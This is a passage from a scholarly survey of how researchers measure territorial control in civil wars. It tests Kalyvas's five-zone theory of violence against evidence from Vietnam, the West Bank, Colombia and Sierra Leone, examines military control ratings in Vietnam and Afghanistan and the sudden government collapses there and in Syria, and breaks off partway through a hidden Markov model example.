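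Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, tested the five zones with wartime records, so they didn't have to rely on old memories. The records came from the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which the American military rated hamlets across South Vietnam every month or quarter for how far the government had pacified them. These data also cover far more places than the Argolid study.

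Kalyvas and Kocher found that the Vietcong used selective violence mainly in hamlets where they were dominant but lacked full control (zone 4). Such violence was much less common in hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, in evenly contested hamlets and in hamlets where the government had more control than the Vietcong. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was total. Because violence was less common in the most contested hamlets, Kalyvas and Kocher urge caution in using violent events as indicators of conflict.

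This is the best evidence for the theory, and it includes the finding that surprised many readers, that there was little violence where the two sides had equal control. But it has two weaknesses. First, the same American system supplied both the ratings of control and the reports of violence. If an officer heard about an assassination and rated the hamlet less secure because of it, the killing would have partly caused the rating that was meant to explain it. Second, the bombing could have affected control by driving people to the Vietcong, which would have helped put some hamlets in zone 5.

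The low level of violence against civilians at parity may also have more than one cause. In his earlier essay, Kalyvas supports his prediction of this with F. J. West's account of Binh Nghia, a Vietnamese village that the two sides shared. Suong, the militia's leader, had declared that he would kill ten children of Vietcong families for every murdered member of a militia family. Fighters on both sides had relatives in the village, so neither side dared to start killing families, and the people who died there were usually fighters. In Kalyvas's model villagers are afraid to inform, whereas in Binh Nghia the armed men were afraid for their own families, but a count of killings would look the same in either case.

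### Where the stronger side found its names

Kalyvas's theory also implies that most of the South Vietnamese government's selective killing should have happened in zone 2, where the government was dominant. But in an unpublished 2012 paper, which Kalyvas summarises in his survey of the field from the same year, Rex Douglass found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested hamlets and on hamlets partly under rebel control. He combined several wartime sources, including an extended version of the hamlet ratings. The theory predicts that people in these hamlets would be too afraid of retaliation to talk, but the government obtained information anyway. Communities that gave it more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence.

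Douglass suggests that the threat of random violence led people to inform. A village that expects shelling might give up a few names to avoid it. This would be a major exception to Kalyvas's rule that indiscriminate violence backfires, at least for a side with enough bombs and shells to make the threat credible.

The government had sources other than villagers. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyses a database from the Phoenix Program, which began in 1968 and coordinated South Vietnamese and American efforts against the civilian side of the rebel organisation. The database covers July 1970 to December 1972 and lists 73,712 suspects. Officials recorded 49,756 of them as "neutralised", meaning captured (22,215), killed (15,438) or surrendered (12,103).

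Douglass matched one entry with the interrogation report of To Van Xiem, an official in the rebels' farmers' association who gave himself up in March 1971. He complained of growing hardship, short rations and almost total government control of the province. The security forces had never heard of him. His interrogation produced a 30-page report with the names and details of 52 other people, which the government got without persuading any villager to denounce a neighbour.

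Killings made up just 31% of the neutralisations in the database, so a test that counts only killings would miss most of them. The database also makes it harder to distinguish selective from indiscriminate violence, because officials recorded some people as suspects after other forces had already captured or killed them. A person who died by chance in a military operation could therefore appear in the files as a chosen target.

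Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found a similar pattern in the West Bank and Gaza. In his summary of two of their papers, Kalyvas says their results largely fit the model but depart from it in some respects, especially in analyses of separate phases of the conflict. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where Israel had incomplete control. There was a moderate amount of selective violence, mainly by Israel, in areas of mixed control, where the model predicts none.

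Bhavnani and his colleagues explain this by dropping the assumptions that a conflict has only two sides and that they are about equally strong. Fatah and Hamas were rivals of each other as well as of Israel, and Israel was so much stronger that it could gather good information in areas its opponents ran. Without these assumptions, the stronger side can use selective violence deep inside its opponents' zones.

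### Neighbourhoods in Barrancabermeja

Gonzalo Vargas tested the model within one Colombian city, Barrancabermeja, where paramilitaries took several neighbourhoods from two rebel groups, the ELN and the FARC, after 1996. He collected detailed data on control and selective violence. As Kalyvas expected, violence became more selective as the fight for the city went on, especially violence by the paramilitaries, who were the incumbent side in this case.

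The locations of the violence fitted the theory less well. The paramilitaries killed selectively in neighbourhoods they controlled or nearly controlled, but also in neighbourhoods the rebels nearly controlled. The rebels used selective violence where they had little control and where the two sides had nearly equal control. According to Kalyvas, Vargas attributed the paramilitaries' reach to guerrilla deserters, who gave them more intelligence than civilians did.

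This could also help explain why the rebels killed fewer people than the model predicts. If the paramilitaries did not need civilian informers in rebel neighbourhoods, the rebels had few informers there to punish. The rebels also relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which a count of murders leaves out.

The paramilitaries killed more people than expected in the neighbourhoods they controlled. Vargas connects these killings with smuggling stolen petrol, running a protection racket, enforcing new rules of conduct and "social cleansing". Smuggling, for example, can give an armed group reasons to kill long after its enemy has left.

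Balcells raises a related objection based on evidence from Spain. In many places, Franco's forces kept killing people after they had won full control, because they wanted to know who opposed the regime and had more than enough volunteers to tell them. The model doesn't account for an armed side that wants to eliminate future opponents as well as present ones. Such a side would easily find informers in zone 1 and would have a use for them. Spain's war was conventional, so it doesn't test the model directly, but an incumbent in an irregular war could easily have the same aim.

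### Rebel attacks in Sierra Leone

Grieco's master's thesis, *Rebel Violence Against Civilians in Sierra Leone* (2016), tests the theory in a war where both the state and the rebels were poorly armed. In 2010, researchers asked leaders in 193 villages near the Gola forest when each attack had happened, who had carried it out and how many people had died. Grieco used a separate human rights survey to divide the war into nine periods of fairly stable control, then drew circles around the known military bases in each period and coded each village by whose circle it fell in.

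That gives 1,737 combinations of village and period, and more than 85% of them had no rebel attack. The final sample has 273 attacks. A third of the attacks killed nobody, the deadliest killed 250 people, and the average was 8.5 deaths.

Grieco uses the number of deaths in an attack as a sign of how selective it was, with fewer deaths meaning more selection. By this measure, the rebels were selective only in areas very close to their bases and were not deterred from indiscriminate violence elsewhere. Grieco argues that rebels in this kind of war have less reason to avoid indiscriminate violence. If the government can't protect people who flee to it, such violence leads few civilians to side with it. Rebels who are always on the move also don't stay long enough to benefit from civilians' goodwill.

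The death toll is a rough measure of whether killers chose their victims individually, since a group can pick out twenty people one by one and a gunman can shoot a single passer-by at random. Grieco's main comparison also groups together all villages that weren't under rebel control, so it can't show whether villages at parity had little violence.

Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein had earlier studied the same war and found no evidence that violence depended on territorial control. They measured control by the relative number of troops in a whole chiefdom. Grieco objects that gathering information depends on how easily soldiers can reach a particular village. A test of the theory can therefore depend heavily on the size of the area that a researcher codes.

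### When control changes

Grieco also found that attacks became more likely and killed more people when the rebels were gaining or losing territory. Kalyvas's survey covers several studies of such losses. In one, Jennifer Ziemke uses detailed data from Angola to argue that armed groups abuse civilians more as they lose control, hoping that fear will keep people from defecting to the enemy. Kalyvas had observed something similar in Algeria.

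Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman attribute the pattern to the fight between the armed groups. They argue that losing rebels attack civilians so that people will blame the government for failing to protect them, which hurts the government and strengthens the rebels' bargaining position. Kalyvas points out that both explanations predict more killing where rebels are losing ground. Choosing between them would require evidence about whom the rebels killed and why.

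A village's code on the five-zone scale shows its current zone but not its earlier ones. A village in zone 3 may have been there for a year, or it may have been in zone 5 last month and have rebels who are desperate to keep it. The original predictions give the same low risk in both cases.

### Does the reply save the theory?

Kalyvas treats these studies as refinements of a baseline model, whose assumptions researchers can relax where a particular war requires it. He adds that in long wars where control changes often, information about people may spread well beyond the territory of the side that uses it, and that cities may make this easier. He would like researchers to build on existing theories instead of producing a new one for every paper.

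The theory's scope has narrowed over time. In the earlier essay, Kalyvas wrote that the model as it stood could apply to all types of civil war. The book limits it to irregular wars, and the 2012 reply adds further conditions. Each restriction is sensible but makes the theory harder to contradict. Selective killing by a government in zone 2, for example, confirms the baseline, but if the government kills in zone 4 instead, a defender can say that it must have been very strong or had good sources among deserters.

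To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the sides' strength and sources of information first, and then predict where the killing will peak. Kalyvas asks for more precise conditions and for tests on new data. But in his reply he mostly derives the conditions from results that the baseline had failed to predict, so there is not yet evidence that they would work in another war.

On the present evidence, the reply keeps the idea that selective violence requires information but drops much of the claim that the zones determine who has it. The theory has fit the Vietcong best, and its clearest failures involve stronger sides that could get names in other ways. Even the Vietcong result is open to Kikuta and colleagues' objection about unmeasured differences in how well violence worked.

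### Describing control and predicting violence

The zones can accurately describe who patrols a village and who can safely sleep there even when predictions based on them about killings are wrong. Vargas had to grade neighbourhoods by control before he could show that paramilitaries killed people in rebel neighbourhoods.

Some of the failures also cast doubt on the description. The Argolid rules code control from garrisons, freedom of movement and secret organisations. A security service might have none of these in a neighbourhood and still know who lives at which address, and be able to kill or arrest them. Under these rules, its rival could be coded as having full control there, although the residents would have good reason to fear both sides. It seems better to treat control and information as different things and measure them separately than to call this a gap in the scale, because researchers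 could not use a single number that combined them to test whether one causes the other.

To test the description on its own, two coders would have to grade the same villages independently, without knowing where anyone had been killed, and compare their codes. The codes should also match other evidence of rule, such as which side collected taxes and drafted young men.

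## Ratings made during wars, and how those wars ended

In two wars, the United States and its allies graded control across a whole country during the fighting, before they could know who would win. American advisers in South Vietnam rated more than 10,000 hamlets every month or quarter, and the NATO mission in Afghanistan rated all 407 districts. Both wars ended when the side rated as holding most of the population suddenly collapsed.

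### How a hamlet got its grade

The US military launched the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967. According to the archive's *User Note* on the files, it was meant to measure the security that the American and South Vietnamese governments together maintained for the population. A good grade could therefore result as much from American troops as from the South Vietnamese state. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger 2022) describes the system as a demographic database combined with monthly surveys, and notes that it was highly controversial even at the time.

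At first, advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) according to their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters didn't always match conditions in the hamlets. The military then hired a consulting firm, which replaced the impressions with 169 questions about security, politics and the economy (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*).

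Most of the raters were army officers ranked major or above. They lived in the districts they rated, each with a small American staff. South Vietnam had 261 districts, and the typical district had 36 hamlets in 1969. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas 2011) compares the officer's task to a county sheriff's task of identifying dangerous neighbourhoods.

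A computer turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups, or submodels. For each group, it started with the five grades equally likely and updated their probabilities after every answer using Bayes' rule. It then took the probability-weighted average of the grades, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and rounded it to a whole number.

Suppose the answers in one submodel gave a hamlet a 50% chance of being an A, 45% of being a B and 5% of being a C. Its score would be 2.5 + 1.8 + 0.15 = 4.45, which rounds down to 4, or B. With chances of 55%, 42% and 3%, the score would be 4.52, which rounds up to 5, or A. The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. A tiny difference in one submodel could therefore change a hamlet's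 final grade.

The formula also required an estimate of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade. The designers asked field officers for these estimates by post. The replies varied widely, and the probabilities often didn't add up to one. John Penquite, the lead designer, concluded that on Vietnam "there are no experts." His team dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

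Critics said the system made the American war effort look better than it was. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they were overworked, passed the job to subordinates and raised the scores over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to fall from 1969 to 1973, the period they study. The historian Gregory Daddis blames the people who collected the data less than the commanders who relied on summary figures without asking what they meant.

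Kocher and colleagues argue that general inflation does little harm to a comparison between hamlets, since it raises all their ratings. This is reasonable as long as advisers didn't inflate some kinds of hamlet more than others. The argument doesn't apply to estimates of what share of the country the government held.

### What bombing did to control

Kocher and colleagues used the ratings to test whether bombing helped the government win hamlets. They took one part of the system, an index of Viet Cong military activity near each hamlet, and labelled its five categories from full government control to full insurgent control. In July 1969, 39% of the 10,075 hamlets were in the two government categories, 31% were contested and 29% were in the two insurgent ones. The index assumes that a continuous and active Viet Cong presence amounts to control.

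The bombing data came from pilots' debriefings, so different agencies supplied the two sets of records. This avoids one weakness of Kalyvas and Kocher's study of selective killing. Kocher and colleagues counted a hamlet as bombed if aircraft had attacked within two kilometres of its centre in September 1969, then looked at its rating in December.

Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, about 39% of those bombed had moved towards government control, compared with nearly 50% of those not bombed. But American aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so the targets may have been places that the government was going to lose anyway.

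To deal with this, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones and found that bombing made a fully insurgent hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way. They also used control in July and August to predict bombing in September, and estimated the effect of the predicted bombing on control in December. Dell and Querubin object that earlier control can affect later control in many ways besides bombing, so it can't be treated as randomly assigned.

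Their own study uses the rounding of hamlet scores into grades. Two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades if their scores fell on either side of a rounding line. Air planners received only the final grades, never the unrounded scores, which the computer didn't print or save. Falling just below a line raised the share of months with a nearby air or artillery strike by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, from an average of 28%. In 1969, when the computer calculated the new grades but nobody sent them to planners, the lines made no difference to bombing.

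The table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average, which was a strike nearby in about one month out of four.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong presence | 19% | +15 points |
| Active local guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
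| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |

Bombing also reduced access to primary school by 16 points and participation in civic organisations by 13. It therefore damaged the ordinary work of government, including the collection of taxes, which Kalyvas uses as a sign of rule. Separate military records and surveys of villagers indicate that bombing also worsened security.

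Crossing a rounding line changed a hamlet's exposure to strikes by only about 5 points, so the figures for average bombing rest on the assumption that damage grows in proportion to exposure. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where planners had so little information that the grade could sway them. Planners with hard intelligence about a target would probably have bombed it whatever its grade.

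The study also shows that the ratings affected the war they were supposed to measure. A low grade led to bombing, which strengthened the Viet Cong and lowered the hamlet's grade further the next quarter, so a rounding error could contribute to a hamlet ending up in a worse category.

Jason Lyall found a different result in Chechnya, where insurgent attacks fell after Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from what each study measured. Insurgents may attack less in a village because they have lost access to it, or because they control it completely and have nobody left to fight. Unlike a count of attacks, a rating of control can distinguish these cases.

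### Five levels for Afghan districts

Resolute Support, the NATO mission that trained and advised Afghan forces, rated districts on five levels. SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, published the results and the criteria (SIGAR 2018). Commanders considered governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications. Level 5 meant full government control, the reverse of Kalyvas's numbering. The table gives some of the criteria and the number of districts at each level in the last assessment, in October 2018.

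| Level | Governance and security | Taxes | Districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Government control | Governor present; insurgent attacks rare and ineffective | The government collects them with little interference | 74 |
| 4. Government influence | Governor present; government forces dominate, but attacks are common | The government collects them; insurgents also do so in some areas | 145 |
| 3. Neutral, reported as contested | No governor; both sides strong and neither dominant | Both sides collect them | 138 |
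| 2. Insurgent influence | No governor; government forces limited and collapse expected | Mostly insurgents collect them | 38 |
| 1. Insurgent control | No meaningful government presence | No effective government taxation | 12 |

Resolute Support had no formula for combining the subjects, unlike the Vietnam system. Commanders weighed them as they saw fit, and in May 2017 the mission told SIGAR that it was improving the method by making it more subjective. A district's level could therefore change because a new commander judged it differently.

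The published summaries usually combined the categories of control and influence. On that basis, the government's share of districts fell from 72% in November 2015 to 57% a year later, 56% in October 2017 and 54% in October 2018. The insurgents' share rose from 7% to 14% by October 2017 and then fell to 12%. Contested districts rose from 21% to 34% over the three years.

Merging the levels hides how little of the country either side fully controlled. In Kalyvas's terms, all three middle levels are contested, so 321 of the 407 districts (79%) were contested in October 2018. The government fully controlled 18% and the insurgents 3%.

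Counting people instead of districts makes the government look stronger. In October 2018, 63.5% of Afghans lived in districts that it controlled or influenced. In the previous year's data, Kabul district alone had about 4.5 million inhabitants, more than a fifth of everyone living in such districts. SIGAR warned that the population figures assign everyone in a district to the same level of control, even though some may live under the other side.

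General John Nicholson, who commanded the mission, had set a goal of government control over 80% of the population by the end of 2019. But his successor's command told SIGAR in March 2019 that it had stopped producing the ratings because they were "of limited decision-making value". SIGAR called them the command's only unclassified measure that had consistently tracked changes on the ground. Heather Robinson, a security specialist at SIGAR, said in its *Operation Oversight* (2019) that offices usually drop a measure when they have a better one, but that nothing had replaced this one.

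### What outside counts disputed

Journalists had been publishing less favourable figures for some time. In January 2018 the BBC reported that the Taliban fully controlled 14 districts and were openly present in another 263, together 70% of the country. Three months earlier, Resolute Support had counted 13 districts under full insurgent control. The two counts nearly agreed on full Taliban control and differed mainly over places where the Taliban moved openly but the government still had a foothold.

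A spokesman for the mission answered that population mattered more than districts, and called the Taliban "a criminal network, not a government in waiting". According to Gulf News' *Taliban active in 70% of Afghanistan, BBC study finds*, he also said that around 12% of Afghans were under full Taliban control. In the mission's data, that 12% also included people in districts under insurgent influence. He therefore overstated full Taliban control, but his argument left out the 24% of people in contested districts.

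Figures from the Long War Journal, published by a Washington research group, show the same pattern. For July 2018, the US military counted 226 districts under government control or influence, 132 contested and 49 on the Taliban's side. Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* gives 145, 199 and 52. The military's ratings seem to have overstated government control much more than they understated Taliban control. In the additional districts that the Journal counted as contested, the government might hold the administrative centre while the Taliban moved freely in the countryside and could tax people well beyond its own positions.

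The Long War Journal's figures are also imperfect, since Lawfare notes that they rely on news reports and on statements by the Taliban and the government, both of which had reasons to exaggerate. The journal counted 217 government districts in November 2017, close to the military's count of 227 that October. Over the next eight months, the journal's count fell by 72 while the military's fell by one. Some of the journal's drop may reflect a stricter standard or better information rather than lost ground.

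### The last ratings and the endings

In South Vietnam, the ratings improved for the government. Its share of hamlets rose from 39% to 42% between July and December 1969 on the index that Kocher and colleagues used, and they report that most hamlets had moved into government control by the second half of 1971. Officials continued the ratings for about a year after the Americans left in 1973, and the surviving files end in 1974.

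The final North Vietnamese offensive began in the Central Highlands in March 1975. President Nguyen Van Thieu ordered the army to abandon most of the highlands, and the retreat turned into a rout. Da Nang, the country's second city, fell on 29 March and Saigon on 30 April. The South Vietnamese government had held most hamlets less than four years earlier.

The last official rating of control in Afghanistan came almost three years before the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, so it doesn't measure control just before the collapse. Resolute Support saw the war as a stalemate, and told SIGAR in January 2019 that the figures supported this view because they had hardly changed since 2017. It added that the Taliban seemed to share the view because they had agreed to talks.

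The Long War Journal kept counting districts, and its count of government-held districts had fallen to 129 by April 2021, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*. Taliban areas effectively surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals before President Joe Biden announced the American withdrawal that month. In December 2018, the US military had described every provincial centre as under government control or influence. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a rating of the centre doesn't show who holds the roads leading to it.

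The Taliban began an offensive in May 2021 and captured more than 80 districts in two months, according to *Taliban doubles number of controlled Afghan districts since May 1* (Long War Journal, 2021). By 31 July, Long War Journal's map showed 223 districts under the Taliban, 113 contested and 73 under the government. On 12 August, three days before Kabul fell, the Taliban held nearly 60% of districts and the government held 16% (Walker, 2021, *The Taliban now controls a majority of districts in Afghanistan*).

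The outcome in Syria was much harder to predict from the map. After Russia and Turkey agreed to a ceasefire in March 2020, the front lines in the northwest barely moved for more than four years. Bashar al-Assad's government held roughly two-thirds of the country, including the largest cities. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the northwestern province of Idlib. They took Aleppo within days, and Assad fled as Damascus fell on 8 December.

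Most of Syria was under segmented sovereignty, with each side ruling its own area behind a front line. Most places there would have been at one end or the other of a five-step scale, while Afghanistan had far more districts in the middle. Both governments collapsed, so a government can collapse even when it fully controls plenty of territory.

### Why control disappeared so fast

All three governments depended on foreign help that had shrunk. American troops left Vietnam in 1973, and Congress then cut military aid. In Afghanistan, the Americans were withdrawing their remaining soldiers and contractors. Assad's ally Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that fought for him. A district's grade reflected what the government could do with its allies in place. Dawn's *Kabul continues to lose control over area, people* reports SIGAR's finding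 that successes in stabilising Afghan districts rarely outlasted the presence of coalition troops and civilians.

The Afghan government had been losing districts for years, so withdrawal can't fully explain the outcome. It also doesn't explain why so many garrisons surrendered while they still had men, in many districts handing over their bases, weapons and vehicles without a fight. These surrenders resemble the bargains over control that Kikuta and colleagues describe, except that one side gave up all of its control.

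A garrison's decision to surrender depends partly on what it expects other garrisons to do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how much this can matter. In a hypothetical group of ten garrisons, the first will surrender whatever happens, the second will surrender once one other has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten then surrender. If the second garrison instead waits for two surrenders, only the first gives up.

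On the day before, a rater would have seen ten garrisons in place and government officials at work in both countries. The countries differed in what one commander would do if another gave up. Neither the Vietnamese questionnaire nor the Afghan criteria measured this directly, although a Resolute Support commander who expected a district to collapse could rate it at level 2. Kalyvas's model would not capture it either, because civilians in the model judge their risks by who is strong now.

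Expectations could also change everywhere at once. When a withdrawal is announced, every garrison in the country learns that it will soon lose help. In Syria, Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December 2024, after his army had lost Aleppo, but more money was unlikely to persuade soldiers to die for a government they expected to fall within days.

South Vietnam's defeat also had a more direct military cause. In 1975 the government lost to North Vietnamese divisions with tanks and artillery. The advisers' questions dealt largely with local insurgency, such as whether a guerrilla squad was active or the Viet Cong were taxing villagers, and a hamlet with no guerrillas could still lie in the path of those divisions. The Syrian rebels likewise used organised units and drones to break through a front line. A scale designed for irregular war isn't suited to predicting the result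 of such an offensive.

The Taliban's advance combined rural control with pressure on the cities. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* describes a strategy of using the countryside as a base and source of recruits while government troops exhausted themselves defending cities with failing supply lines. A district's location therefore matters as well as its grade, but a national percentage counts all districts alike. A provincial capital might be hardly affected by the loss of twenty remote valleys, yet could be cut off by the loss of the three districts around it.

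Together, these explanations suggest that local grades can miss a national tipping point, but the three cases are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the official ratings stopped before the final offensive, so they could not have recorded it. The Long War Journal's map did show the Afghan government's position getting worse and, months in advance, the encirclement of the capitals, but it couldn't show whether Kabul would fall in August, the following year or not at all. Syria is the clearest case of an up-to-date map that gave little hint of what was coming.

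These wars also stand out because their governments collapsed. To know how often governments that are losing territory fall suddenly, one would also have to count those that lost similar amounts and survived.

### Fighting after the capital fell

A single date for the Taliban's takeover would leave out the fighting that followed the fall of Kabul. Remnants of the Afghan army regrouped in Panjshir and several nearby districts, and the Taliban defeated them by 6 September 2021, three weeks after entering the capital. Roggio (2022) recounts in *Mapping the Fall of Afghanistan* that resistance grew again in the spring of 2022, and that the Taliban sent more forces to the area but had not defeated it by that August.

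Syria was further from complete control when its capital changed hands. A Kurdish-led force still held about a quarter of the country, mostly in the northeast, and Turkish-backed groups held land along the northern border. In July 2025, more than seven months after Assad fled, government forces battled local Druze fighters for the southern province of Suwayda. The war in Vietnam came closest to ending in complete control, but FULRO, a movement of highland minorities, kept up a small insurgency for years.

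The fall of the capital dates the end of the old central government better than it dates the start of the new one's control over the rest of the country. After 15 August 2021 the Afghan government could no longer pay soldiers, appoint governors or call for foreign aircraft, and resistance in Panjshir didn't reverse that. But people in Panjshir were not yet under Taliban rule in late August, while people in some southern districts had been under it for years.

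### How much of Myanmar the army holds

Myanmar's civil war shows that a government can lose a great deal of territory without losing the capital. The army seized power in February 2021 and has since fought new resistance groups and older ethnic armies. Estimates of how much territory the army controls differ widely, partly because they count different things.

In May 2024, the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of former United Nations experts, judged that the army had lost full authority over townships with 86% of the country's land and 67% of its people. Full authority is a strict standard, because the army can hold a town and still not meet it if resistance fighters move about in the surrounding township. A BBC World Service study that December assessed more than 14,000 groups of villages, which are much smaller than townships, and found that the army fully controlled 21% of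 the land and its opponents controlled 42%.

The remaining 37% or so was contested. The army's share in that study is 21% if only full control counts, but up to 58% if contested land counts too. The higher figure would overstate where an official can travel safely, while the lower one would leave out villages where people might still meet an army patrol.

The army's census and elections provide other measures of its control. In the October 2024 census, officials fully counted only 145 of the 330 townships, or 44%. They partially counted another 127 and did not count the other 58. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the army held elections in about 260 townships, nearly four-fifths of the total, although many of these voted only in some areas. Holding an election requires less control than completing a census, because polling stations need guarding for only a day and officials don't have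 to reach every household.

The 14% and 80% figures cover different units and use different tests of control, so the difference between them does not measure how much territory the army recovered. The army did retake some ground in 2025, including Lashio, a northeastern city that an ethnic army returned under Chinese pressure. To measure that recovery, a researcher would need to repeat one of the earlier surveys with the same areas and the same definition of control.

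## Estimating control from records of attacks and battles

Few wars have ratings like those from Vietnam and Afghanistan. *Near-Real Time Analysis of War and Economic Activity during Russia's Invasion* (Zhukov 2023) notes that data on how control changed over time exist for only a handful of conflicts. Researchers therefore often use measures they distrust. *Satellite and Mobile Phone Data Reveal How Violence Affects Seasonal Migration* (2025) relies on NATO's ratings of Afghan districts while citing reports that they severely understate insurgent control. The researchers knew of no other public measure that tracked changes in control during that period.

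Studies that compare many countries use cruder substitutes. One common dataset records whether a rebel group controls territory, but not where. Other studies use a place's distance from the capital, which never changes.

Records of individual attacks and battles cover far more wars, and they give the date and location of each event. Since about 2016, several researchers have tried to use these records to estimate who controlled each place.

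### What the event datasets record

Three datasets supply most of the material:

- The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED) starts in 1989. It separates fighting that involves a state from fighting between other armed groups and from one-sided violence against civilians.
- The Global Terrorism Database lists terrorist attacks. For attacks since 1997, it also notes whether there is doubt that the event was terrorism.
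- The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) has a wider scope that includes riots and communal fighting. For Africa alone, it had 42,738 reports of battles between 1997 and 2016, according to *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019).

ACLED has also coded battles by whether control of territory changed. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) quotes the definitions of the three types. In the first, a rebel group or militia takes a place it didn't hold before. In the second, the government regains a place. In the third, control doesn't change, whether the government or the rebels held the place before the battle.

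These codes show who held a place after a battle, but not how completely. They also leave out transfers of control that happen without violence, and Kikuta and colleagues found many of these.

### Inferring control from rebel tactics

*Measuring Territorial Control in Civil Wars Using Hidden Markov Models* (Anders, Xu and colleagues 2017) proposed estimating control from the kind of violence in a place. The political scientist Therese Anders developed the idea into a full method in *Territorial control in civil wars* (Anders 2019), which the *Journal of Peace Research* published as Anders (2020). The method treats control as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers cannot observe but can estimate from its visible effects.

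The method assumes that rebels would rather fight soldiers than commit terrorism. Terrorism can alienate the civilians they depend on and doesn't win territory. Rebels therefore use it mainly where they are too weak to fight. For example, Boko Haram, the Islamist group in northeastern Nigeria, turned to suicide bombings after the government retook its strongholds in 2015. Where rebels are stronger, they use ambushes, raids and small battles, which Anders calls conventional tactics.

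Anders therefore expects mostly terrorism where the government is dominant, mostly battles where the rebels are dominant, and similar amounts of both where the two sides have equal control. There should be little violence of any kind where either side has full control.

This partly conflicts with Kalyvas's theory, which predicts that insurgents will assassinate suspected informers mainly in zone 4, where the insurgents are dominant. The Vietcong did this. If the Global Terrorism Database counted such killings as terrorism and they outnumbered nearby battles, the method would place the area in zone 2 instead.

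To apply the theory, Anders divides a country into hexagonal cells about 28 kilometres across and estimates control in each cell every month. Each cell is nearly 700 square kilometres, so villages in different zones may share one estimate.

Counting only the events inside each cell would make the results depend on where the grid happens to lie. In Anders's illustration, moving the grid by a quarter changes the classification of two cells out of three. Anders therefore lets every event count towards nearby cells, with a weight that falls with distance and time:

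- An attack 10 kilometres from a cell's centre has a distance weight of 0.97, and one 25 kilometres away has a weight of 0.15.
- The time weight starts close to 1. By the second month it is 0.95, and it drops to 0.62 a month later and 0.11 the month after that.

Multiplying the two weights gives an event's contribution. In its third month, an attack 25 kilometres away counts as about 0.09 of an attack (0.15 × 0.62).

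Anders adds up these contributions separately for terrorism, using the Global Terrorism Database, and for battles, using UCDP GED. Anders then adjusts for how common each kind of event was across the country that month and puts the cell into one of four categories: little violence, similar amounts of both kinds, mostly terrorism, or mostly battles.

A hidden Markov model then estimates control from the sequence of monthly categories. Its emission probabilities give the chance of seeing each category of violence in each zone. Its transition probabilities give the chance that a cell in one zone will be in a given zone the next month. The table shows the emission probabilities and the chance of staying in the same zone. It uses Kalyvas's zone numbers, which run in the opposite direction from Anders's.

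| Zone | Little violence | Similar amounts | Mostly terrorism | Mostly battles | Same zone next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full government | 60% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 2. Dominant government | 5% | 17.5% | 60% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 3. Parity | 5% | 60% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| 4. Dominant rebel | 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 60% | 15% |
| 5. Full rebel | 60% | 17.5% | 5% | 17.5% | 25% |

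Researchers usually estimate the probabilities in this kind of model from cases where the answer is known, but there were too few reliable records of control to do that. Anders chose the emission probabilities by judgement and adapted the transition probabilities from changes that Kalyvas observed in the Greek Civil War. The replication files (Anders, in *Replication code*) include a test of how the Nigerian estimates change with different emission probabilities.

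Under the model's transition probabilities, control changes very fast. A cell at parity has an 85% chance of moving to dominant government control within a month. Kalyvas coded the Argolid villages at only four points over about thirteen months. If Anders's figures come from those villages, they describe changes over several months, but the model uses them as monthly probabilities.

### A worked example with three states

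A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model selects a sequence. Suppose a cell has three possible states, government control, contested and rebel control, each equally likely at the start. Each state produces the following kinds of month.

| Control | Quiet | Mostly terrorism | Mostly battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Contested | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Rebel | 70% | 5% | 25% |

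A cell under either side's control has an 80% chance of staying that way the next month, a 15% chance of becoming contested and a 5% chance of passing to the other side. A contested cell has a 60% chance of staying contested and a 20% chance of going to each side.

Suppose a cell has mostly battles in the first month and is quiet in the second. Control could have followed nine possible sequences. Each sequence's score is the chance of mostly battles in the first month, multiplied by the chance of the transition and the chance of quiet in the second month. If the rebels held the cell in both months, the score is 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.140. The table gives all nine scores.

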